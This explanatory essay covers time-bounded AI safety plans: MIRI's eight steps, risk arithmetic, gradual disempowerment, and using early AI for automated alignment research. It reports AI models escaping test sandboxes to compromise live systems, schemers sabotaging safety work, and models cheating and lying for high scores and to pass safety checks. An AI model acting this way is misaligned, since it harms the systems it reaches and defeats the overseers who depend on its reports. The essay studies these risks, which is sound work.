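# Time-bounded safety goals: using early transformative AI to get through a period of acute risk

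## What is an acute risk period, and what does it mean to aim only at getting through it?

A time-bounded safety goal is to avoid catastrophe until a stated condition holds, rather than forever. AI safety plans with this goal aim to get through a dangerous stretch of years without an irreversible disaster, and to use the powerful AI available in those years to greatly reduce the danger. This stretch is called the acute risk period, and the change that ends it is called the end condition.

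England's lockdown in January 2021 is a familiar example of aiming only to get through an acute risk period. The British government imposed it to keep hospitals from overflowing while it vaccinated the people most at risk, and planned to reopen as the vaccinations took effect. The lockdown made sense only because vaccination was expected to reduce the risk while it lasted.

Transformative AI is AI that can change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For instance, it could do most of the scientific research that people now do, so that decades' worth of new medicines and machines arrive in a few years. "Early" transformative AI means the first such systems. Superintelligence is more advanced AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, not just in one field such as mathematics.

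Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped the controlled environments where it was testing their hacking skills and had compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had intended only to measure those skills inside the test environments.

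The acute risk period is the time during which advanced AI carries a high chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described one version of it in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017. He expected a period of at least a year in which even a careful developer could not yet safely use its own system to stop others from destroying the world, while anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world at once.

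A stable period is a later time of low risk when people can take their time deciding about the long-term future. For example, they might spend thirty years deciding what rights a digital copy of a human mind should have, without a rival's AI project forcing them to answer sooner.

### MIRI's eight steps

MIRI put these pieces together in December 2017, in the "strategic background" to its yearly fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run future and asked for the likeliest way that it could come about, then asked the same of the answer, and went on until it reached something people could begin at once. It wrote of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly a person's breadth of ability; the first AGI would be early transformative AI in the sense given above. In order, from the far future back to the present, the steps are these:

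1. A good long-run future. Humanity works out the best future it can, for all sentient beings, and brings it about.
2. A stable period before that. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what such a future looks like, so people need time to improve their knowledge and judgement, and to solve alignment for fully autonomous AI.
3. An end to the acute risk period before the stable period can begin.
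4. A risk-mitigating technology with which somebody ends it. MIRI thought that several future technologies might serve, and named none.
5. Task-directed AI that develops this technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other means of ending the period. If people could use early AGI safely at all, it reasoned, they could have it do a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs that would be enough.
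6. A "minimal aligned AGI" to do those jobs, meaning an aligned system with no more capabilities than the jobs require.
7. Two conditions for building one: a well-run project that is ahead of its rivals, and developers who understand how their system works inside.
8. A deliberate choice, early on, of approaches to AI that make systems easier to understand and align.

For the seventh step, MIRI wanted the project to have strong security, secrecy about dangerous findings, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and ample resources, and to give alignment work heavy priority. Yudkowsky set standards for some of these. Security should be good enough that a major government couldn't quietly steal the code by routine means. Resources should be enough to keep the project at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors, and he counted two years as adequate. A developer's lead is how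 many months or years it is ahead of the next developer. The project needs a lead because of the dangerous year he expected. If it takes a year to make a system safe enough to use and the nearest rival is six months behind, the rival reaches the same dangerous capability while the project still has half of its safety work to do.

The eighth step also follows from how short the lead would be. MIRI doubted that developers could align most kinds of AGI after building them without "long, multi-year delays", which would use up a lead of one or two years. Alignment work therefore had to start with the choice of design. Developers needed to be able to explain what problem each part of the system was solving and why the parts were safe together, much as the makers of secure software can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes.

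AI has not developed that way. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights that no human wrote, so nobody can say with certainty why a system made a particular choice. The 2017 route is therefore in trouble at its eighth step, the one closest to the present.

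How much that matters depends on how the list was meant. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen, supposing that things turned out well, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. Some readers had mistaken it for MIRI's organisational plan and thought MIRI meant to build the AGI itself. MIRI also thought that other, less likely paths deserved some of the world's effort, and it believed that no existing project met all the conditions in step seven.

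Some steps in the argument are also weaker than others. Steps one to three concern the order in which to make decisions, and someone with no view about AI technology could accept them. Steps four to eight add a bet that AI itself will provide a way out of the acute risk period sooner than anything else can, and someone who accepts the first three steps could still reject that bet.

### Why the danger comes before the future

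MIRI favored postponing the choice of what long-term future humanity should aim for, because that choice is irreversible and people would be making it under a deadline. If AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, somebody has to respond quickly. Anyone who uses that moment to lock in one vision of the best future can choose the wrong vision and can also make mistakes in carrying it out. If people end the danger first, they can make the choice without that deadline.

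The obvious alternative is to skip the intermediate steps and build, on the first attempt, an AI that works out what humanity would want on reflection and then pursues it. Its developers would have to solve the hardest version of alignment with their earliest systems, before somebody less careful caught up. Step five needs a system that can do a few engineering jobs and stop. That looks easier but may not be, because "harmful" in "do this job without harmful side effects" covers a lot that would have to be specified, and "what this person wants" might have a simpler mathematical description. The deadline is still a reason to choose the limited job, because once it is finished people can take up the larger problem whenever they like.

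The more troubling objection is about power. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that whoever uses AI to end the acute risk period has something close to a veto over what anyone does with such AI afterwards. In his scenario, the first system could not defend against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop everyone else from building one, and every later use of AGI would need their consent. He thought that if they were narrow-minded, most of the value of the future could be lost for good. The waiting time is therefore safe only if the right people control the AI, which is why step seven lists a commitment to the common good alongside computing power and security. Bensinger described this commitment as care for both the present and the far future, with enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good.

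All of this depends on the "if" that opens MIRI's third step. Someone who thinks AGI carries no significant chance of catastrophe in the coming decades has no deadline to remove and no reason to put some tasks ahead of others.

### "Minimal aligned" and "minimally aligned"

MIRI added a note to its page after at least two readers misread the sixth step, taking "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI". On that reading, developers should do the least alignment work they can get away with, deploy the system at once, and rely on its weakness to keep everyone safe.

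MIRI meant that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few capabilities as the job allows. Every extra capability is one more thing to align and one more place where something can fail. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine needs to know a lot of biochemistry, but it doesn't need to be good at persuading people.

Minimality also applies to the plan. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) held that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. By "least dangerous" he meant the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking by the AI, even if another plan involves fewer physical actions that look risky.

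Bensinger added that safety must not depend on the system being weak, since a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended. One reader asked about a developer who keeps a system small because of a known, unsolved flaw that will appear only at some larger scale. The reply was that a project that has to rely heavily on such a limit with its first AGI is probably in a very bad position. A promising design would never search for the unwanted solution, so its owners would not have to withhold hardware to stop it from succeeding.

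In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) moved away from the route it had described and began pressing for an international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. MIRI did not want it to be permanent, and wrote that humanity never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy.

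### The three parts of a time-bounded goal

The lockdown and the eight steps have the same three parts: an end condition, something that must not happen before it is met, and something that people must achieve by then. Removing any of them changes the goal. If nobody has anything to achieve, the danger is the same at the end of the period as at the start. Without an end condition, the goal becomes permanent prevention, a respectable but different aim.

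One proposed American bill contains both a time-bounded measure and a permanent one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, with no end condition. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this ban as permanent and says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

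| | Must not happen meanwhile | People must achieve meanwhile | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's 2021 lockdown | Hospitals overflow | Vaccination of those most at risk | The vaccinations take effect |
| MIRI's eight steps | Somebody destroys the world with AI | An aligned AI, and a risk-mitigating technology developed with it | Nobody can destroy the world with AI any longer |
| The bill's pause | Companies develop more advanced AI | A regulator, with rules and model reviews | The regulator is running and has its rules |
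| The bill's ban | Anyone develops or deploys superintelligence | Nothing that would lift the ban | None |

The pause shows that a time-bounded goal need not involve using AI, since legislators and officials would do everything it requires. It ends once a regulator exists, which anyone can check, but a regulator could exist without the danger having decreased. MIRI's condition describes the danger itself, but it is hard to see how anyone would confirm that it holds. MIRI faced the same problem with its proposed halt, and conceded that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to continue.

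A permanent ban avoids that judgement because nobody has to decide when to lift it. But it has to hold against every future developer, and it would prevent whatever good the forbidden technology could have done, including any help in ending the danger. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that only match human performance across a wide range of tasks. That would probably outlaw the task-directed AGI of MIRI's fifth step, and with it the use of early AI to get past the risk. Some people in the industry would accept that loss. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

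## Is it enough to survive one dangerous period?

Surviving a dangerous period does lasting good only if the danger afterwards is much lower. A small risk that never goes away can add up to more than a large one that lasts a few years. Simple arithmetic shows how low the later risk has to be.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. If it is h every year, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. At 10% a year for five years, the chance of survival is 0.9^5, or 59%. At 2% a year, the chance of survival takes 26 years to fall to 59%, and after a century it is 13%. If the hazard rate is 10% a year for five years and then drops to 0.01%, the chance of surviving the century is 58%.

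The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this arithmetic to AI month by month. Monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. One company at that cap for a year has an H of 0.12, or an 11% chance of catastrophe. Three companies at the cap for a year bring the chance to about 30%, and one company at the cap for ten years brings it to 70%. The cap might therefore be tolerable for a short period, but not indefinitely.

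Gan also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a given AI system in the world, and it builds up the longer the system is there. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system, and it depends on how far developers increase capability rather than how fast. A mountaineer faces state hazard for each day spent at high altitude and step hazard for each stretch climbed.

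Slowing down therefore raises the total risk unless people use the extra time to reduce the hazards enough to compensate. Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes this unmeasured figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same figure and assigns half of the total hazard to each source. On that split, taking twice as long without getting any safer would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 88%, because the state hazard doubles. If people used the extra time to halve every hazard, the chance would drop to about 65%.

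### What a safe future would be worth

The philosopher David Thorstad works with centuries instead of months in *High risk, low reward*. His starting model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v, and every century the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

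v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk stays at 20% a century forever, the expected value of humanity's future is 4v, or only four more centuries' worth of value, however long humanity might otherwise have lasted.

Now suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a lower rate, s. The expected value becomes

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^N] + (1 − r)^N · v(1 − s)/s.

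The part in square brackets covers the dangerous centuries. The rest is the chance of surviving them multiplied by the value of the safer future that follows. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the total is 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.64 × 999v, or about 641v, nearly all of which comes from the later centuries.

The table also gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

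| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 4v | 0.1v |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 1% | 65v | 1.6v |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 641v | 16v |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 111v | 2.8v |
| 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.1% | 4v | 0.1v |

If the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the same safety work is worth 160 times as much as it would be if the risk never fell. Thorstad concludes that safety work is less valuable if the risk stays high, because whatever it saves this century will probably be lost in one of the next few. This surprises many people who worry about extinction, who tend to think that a higher risk makes the work more valuable. The work has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

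To illustrate why the period must be short, he imagines someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to devote a lot of resources to surviving, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

In the 641v case, removing all the danger from the two bad centuries would raise the expected value to 1,001v. Halving the later risk instead, from 0.1% to 0.05% a century, would raise it to 1,281v. On these numbers, a project that gets people through the acute risk period somewhat less safely but leaves them much safer afterwards could be the better choice. That depends on counting people who live a thousand centuries from now as much as people alive today. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive now would put getting through the acute period safely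 first.

The model also leaves out the possibility that later centuries will hold more people or better lives. Thorstad tries a version in which value grows linearly from one century to the next. If the risk stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v, which is still small.

### The time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many civilisations discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would limit what they did with that power and survive, while others would die out. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everybody would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have come later. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one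 in six.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies Sagan's idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes powerful AI as a rite of passage for humanity, with a much better world on the other side.

Thorstad agrees that a short time of perils would make safety work extremely valuable, but he objects that people have assumed risk will fall afterwards without showing why. They think risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so by that reasoning risk should rise. They also need risk to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1% a century.

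Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. He replies that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population. A single actor representing everyone would have a constituency at most twenty times larger than any of theirs, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction.

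Another hope is that people will settle other planets. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that all natural risks together amount to only one in ten thousand per century. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad takes the economic argument most seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve, which some economists think pollution follows. Thorstad objects that the early version of this model tied risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that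 societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that this raises too many questions to settle in a paper. MIRI's eight steps rely on this argument, so his critique does not refute them. But it does mean that anyone who follows those steps has to explain what will keep the risk low after the AI has completed its task.

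### Why the risk might fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, concede that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without arguing for it, and they try to supply an argument. They start by adding up the hazard over all future time. Survival is possible only if the total is finite, so the hazard has to keep falling fast enough. If it halves each time the elapsed time doubles, the total is still infinite and catastrophe is certain in the end, but if it drops to a quarter each time, the total is finite and humanity has a chance of lasting.

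Standing still at a risky level of technology therefore guarantees an eventual catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower than today, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would probably go wrong. This argument applies to state hazard, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology. If the danger comes only from developing new technology, stopping completely is the safest course.

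They then add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. In their model, unlike the one Thorstad criticised, better technology always raises the hazard unless the government acts. Risk still rises and then falls if the value people place on extra consumption drops quickly enough as they get richer. In one simulation, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and still rising, yet humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth.

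This answers Thorstad's point about consumption, but his doubt about whether societies spend enough on safety remains. The government in the model chooses the best policy available, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the benefit of faster growth could shrink or reverse if real governments do worse. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner consider a world that transformative AI runs without reducing existential risks. The hazard keeps rising slowly as the economy grows, and extinction is eventually certain. The two models differ mostly in whether anyone spends the new wealth on safety, which economic theory cannot settle.

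Other replies are more specific about what would lower the risk. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons that the researcher Carl Shulman gave in 2022 for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap detection and sterilisation could protect people from engineered diseases, and local production could let a damaged economy recover. Two of his reasons depend on AI. Aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce the same treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

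Matthew Rendall, replying to Thorstad in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that superintelligence is at most a one-time risk, rather than one that recurs every century. Either it is impossible or people will face the transition to it once, and if they survive, it won't kill them later. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a similar view, arguing that the danger would rise sharply when the first superintelligence appeared and then probably stop growing, because the system would either have caused a catastrophe or be able to prevent all others.

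That is the best case for thinking that surviving one dangerous period might be enough, but it depends on there being only one trial. If a careful company builds a safe superintelligence in one year and a careless one builds its own two years later, people face the danger again, as they do whenever a safe system designs a successor. The first success ends the danger only if it protects people from every later attempt, which is the role Shulman gives to aligned AI. Rendall accepts that the other risks have to be reduced permanently, not just for a while.

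Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the risk will fall by itself. But there is at least a way for people to lower the risk from AI, and a time-bounded plan has to include that work. A plan that only gets the first powerful systems built without disaster would not reduce the later risk.

### Harm without a crisis

All of these calculations assume that a catastrophe is an event that either happens in a given year or doesn't. Some researchers think AI could ruin humanity's future without any such event, or with one that only completes a decline already under way.

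In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture, an abrupt and enormous event such as a superintelligence taking over. In accumulative risk, smaller harms such as AI-written propaganda, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently. Each of these harms looks like an ordinary social problem, which people who study existential risk usually treat as a separate subject.

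Her picture still fits the arithmetic if we split the hazard rate into how often serious shocks occur and how likely society is to fail to recover from one. Suppose that a serious shock, such as a financial crash or a large cyberattack, comes once every twenty years on average. If a healthy society has a 1% chance of failing to recover, the hazard is 0.05% a year. If years of smaller harms raise that chance to 40%, the hazard is 2% a year, even though shocks are no more common than before. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a decade without a serious shock is weak evidence that the hazard is low. A time-bounded goal can handle accumulative risk if its end condition covers how well society would recover from a shock, as well as whether anyone can still build a dangerous AI.

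Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into a plan for surviving one dangerous period. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI trying to seize power. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

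If AI does the work more cheaply, workers stop being paid for it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A government that taxes AI profits needs its citizens less, as governments funded by oil do today. AI police and soldiers also won't refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues explain that the obvious remedy, using taxes on AI to support everybody, could make things worse because people would depend on a government that no longer needs them.

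At first this might look like success, because people could be richer than ever even as they had less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Later, people might be unable to afford land, energy or even food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them. By then they would have little power left to change course.

The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, so it is hard to say how likely the outcome is. It also depends on AI replacing people in almost every role. Those who see AI as a normal technology doubt this will happen soon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalls or governments halt it, people might keep enough of their jobs to keep their influence. But the argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned,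 so it is a problem for plans that end once AI is aligned. Every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control. Good alignment might speed this up, since people hand over more work to systems they trust.

It is also a problem for MIRI's stable period. If people gradually lose influence while they are still deciding about the long-term future, they may be unable to carry out their decision, so waiting is safe only if something keeps them in charge in the meantime.

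Amodei is more hopeful. He shares the worry that democracy could weaken once the economy no longer needs most people, and he wants companies and governments to cushion the change with measures such as reassigning staff and progressive taxes. He sees these as ways to gain time until AI can help redesign markets to work for everyone. That is a time-bounded plan for a gradual harm, and it could work if voters still have enough power to insist on the redesign when it is ready.

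To check whether people are losing influence to AI, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments track how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch still comes from human authors. An end condition could require that people keep a minimum share of the decisions, spending and authorship. Unlike a temporary ban, this minimum would have to stay in force after the danger has passed, because companies and governments would still gain by replacing people.

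## How could early AI do the research that makes later AI safe?

In MIRI's eight steps, people align the first AGI themselves. That could take longer than the acute risk period allows, especially if AI is meanwhile speeding up the research that makes AI more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading alternative called automated alignment research, in which AI does a growing share of the alignment research as its abilities improve. Starting with early AI, each system would help make the next one safe.

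### One generation at a time

In outline, a developer following this plan would go through five steps:

1. Check the first research AI. The developer has an AI that does alignment research about as well as leading human experts. It looks for signs that the AI is scheming, meaning that it is covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. A scheming AI could sabotage everything that follows.
2. Put many copies to work. Thousands of copies look for ways to train a slightly more capable successor to do what its developers intend. They propose methods, run experiments and criticise each other's results.
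3. Produce a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely the successor is to be dangerous. The evidence might include how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat, what researchers find when they examine its inner workings, and how well the same training worked on earlier models.
4. Deploy the successor if it passes. If it fails, the copies go back to work on it, or the developer stops.
5. Repeat, with the successor as the new researcher.

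If the developer can't fully trust an AI, the plan may rely on limiting what the AI can do and overseeing its work.

The repetition also needs a stopping point. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a playbook for an imaginary developer called Magma. The playbook's planning ends at outcomes such as a long coordinated pause, or AI that does development and safety work well enough for Magma's human technical staff to retire. The staff could retire without AI getting the final say. Jan Leike, one of the originators of the plan to use early AI for safety research, disavows giving AI that authority, according to *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

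The steps in capability from one AI system to the next should be small because evidence about one system is a good guide to the next only if the two are alike. A training method that worked on one model will probably work on a slightly larger one built in nearly the same way. An AI researcher only a little weaker than the system it studies also has a fair chance of understanding what that system is doing. If something does go wrong, a successor only slightly more capable than its overseers may not be able to stop them from retraining it.

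But smaller steps mean more of them, and each is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a developer needs ten steps, with a 4% chance at each of deploying a misaligned successor without noticing. Its chance of getting through all ten is 0.96^10, or 66%. If it takes twenty steps of half the size and the risk per step falls to 2%, its chance of success barely changes, at 67%. If the risk per step falls to 1%, its chance of success rises to 82%. Halving the size of the steps is worthwhile only if it more than halves the risk of each one. The extra steps may also take more time, during which the state hazard in Gan's arithmetic keeps building up.

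A commenter on Michael Dickens's essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (2026) described the problem with a function, P(x, y, t), which is the chance that people and trusted AIs of capability x can align an AI of capability y in time t. No developer knows enough about P to calculate how big each step in capability should be or how long to spend on it. The commenter thought P was hard to raise and very easy to lower, for example by letting AI reason in a form that people can't read.

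### Leike's proposal and the Superalignment team

Leike proposed in 2022 aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment, a software industry term for the simplest version of a product that customers would find useful. He meant an AI just good enough and safe enough to take over much of the work of aligning stronger systems.

Leike's proposal resembles MIRI's "minimal aligned AGI", except that MIRI wanted its system to develop a technology that would end the danger. Leike's system would do research, and the danger would shrink as the results accumulated, without any single decisive act.

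OpenAI adopted the idea in 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The plan had hardly begun, so its end is poor evidence about whether the technical idea works, though it is better evidence that a company can abandon a safety project well before its deadline. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he worked on an early test of the idea.

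### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan in his 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He starts with a simple model of a single developer. Its capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range runs up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave containing slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough patience to stand still until the way is clear.

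Two feedback loops matter here. In the capability loop, AI does research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. If this loop runs away, AI progress accelerates rapidly, which is called an intelligence explosion. Some acceleration may be close. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its share listing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

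In the safety loop, AI that is already safe to use helps widen the safety range. It might find better training methods, improve tests for dangerous behaviour, or design ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement. The developer can then safely use a more capable AI, which does more of this work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to help people restrain it.

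The safety loop has to run fast enough to keep the top of the safety range above the frontier. As a hypothetical example, if the frontier started at 10 on some common scale and grew by 20% a month, while the top of the safety range started at 15 and grew by 10% a month, the frontier would overtake it in less than five months. This would happen even though each month's safety gain was larger than the last. A temporary pause in capability research would postpone the crossing, but it would prevent it only if the safety loop also sped up.

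Carlsmith thinks the best time to use AI for this work is when it is strong enough to improve safety radically but, even if misaligned, has no realistic way to overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He calls this range of capability the "sweet spot". The plan is to reach it, stay there as long as possible, and have AI do an enormous amount of safety work there. People can also extend the range, for instance by using AI to find and fix the security holes that a rogue AI would exploit.

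If people can hold AI development back for only a year in total, they may do best to spend that year inside the range, because huge numbers of AIs could then do the research that humans would mostly have to do in an earlier pause. Carlsmith admits that this could be wrong, because governments and companies that practise slowing down early may find it easier later. There is also good reason to doubt anyone who develops AI as fast as possible and promises to slow down at the last moment.

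There may be no range of capability in which AI can transform safety research but can't yet take over. Even if there is, developers may pass through it too quickly to get much done. Above that range, people would depend on AI choosing not to overpower them. Carlsmith thinks AI could still help with safety at that stage, but only if people had already made a lot of progress on shaping AI's motivations.

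### Does alignment have to come first?

One objection is that the plan is circular, because people can't trust AI with alignment research until it is aligned, which is what the research is supposed to achieve. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 called this an "ordering error". As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders would rather pause AI and find ways to make people more intelligent, so that those people can solve alignment.

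Carlsmith replies that aligning a research AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. People might be able to align a research AI, and then get its help with the rest, even if they couldn't align a superintelligence unaided. The comparison is sound, but both tasks could still be too hard. Carlsmith also supports careful work on enhancing human intelligence, but doubts that anyone could sustain a pause for as long as that work might take.

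People also have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, or they can't train AI to produce it. Carlsmith says the difficulty depends on the kind of research. Some of it can be scored, for example by how often a model lies. Much of it is ordinary experimental science, which experts have a good record of judging. The rest is conceptual and closer to philosophy, such as working out what a convincing case for a system's safety would look like. Experts can judge this work only by thinking and arguing, and they often disagree. He would automate the experimental work first, then use that automated research to test ways of checking the conceptual work. Companies have commercial reasons to help, since those that want AI to discover drugs also need to judge its research, but their solutions might come too late for alignment. Bowkis and colleagues warn that even AI that isn't trying to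 deceive anyone could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong.

A separate danger is that a power-seeking AI might do excellent work on capabilities while quietly sabotaging work on safety. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he hoped that the first capable research AIs would be similar enough not to scheme either. Developers could also give AI short, limited tasks that require no long-term goals. The last option, which Carlsmith describes as frightening, is to use an AI that schemes anyway, but only for research that developers can check very thoroughly, and only until they find a way to rule out scheming.

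The evidence on current models is mixed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most of them seemed pretty well aligned, although he was very worried about future ones. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the training method behind ChatGPT, was gloomier in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He argued that training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A model can do this without any long-term plan to seize power, but it still makes the first step of using early AI for safety research harder, because a model that wants high scores will also want to pass its safety check.

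Some critics deny that each generation of AI will help make the next one safer as readily as it helps make the next one more capable. They argue that more capable AI speeds up capability research almost automatically, because companies profit from the results and can measure them easily. Safety research has weaker incentives and vaguer measures of success, so each advance in AI might widen the gap between capability and safety. On this view, safety can catch up only if capability research stops.

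Carlsmith shares much of this worry. He says that AI might learn to automate capability research much earlier than safety research, that too little time might remain, and that companies might invest too little. He answers that people have to supply the effort, money and time. This is a demand on companies and governments, and it gives no reason to expect that they will meet it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth also objected, in the comments on Carlsmith's essay, that humanity's survival depends on the safety range of every developer, which a model of one developer obscures. Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay had acknowledged this complication and that he had kept the model simple on purpose. But the complication matters a great deal to a plan of many small steps, because a careful developer can take those steps only while it is ahead of the careless ones.

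### What AI researchers have done so far

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the best-known test of automated alignment research. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem of training a strong AI using only a weaker AI's judgement, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are.

The score is the share of the gap between the two AIs that a method recovers:

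(score of the strong AI after training − score of the weak AI) / (score of the strong AI trained on correct answers − score of the weak AI).

If the weak AI is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80% with correct answers to learn from, a method that gets the strong one to 75% scores 0.75, because it closes 15 points of the 20-point gap.

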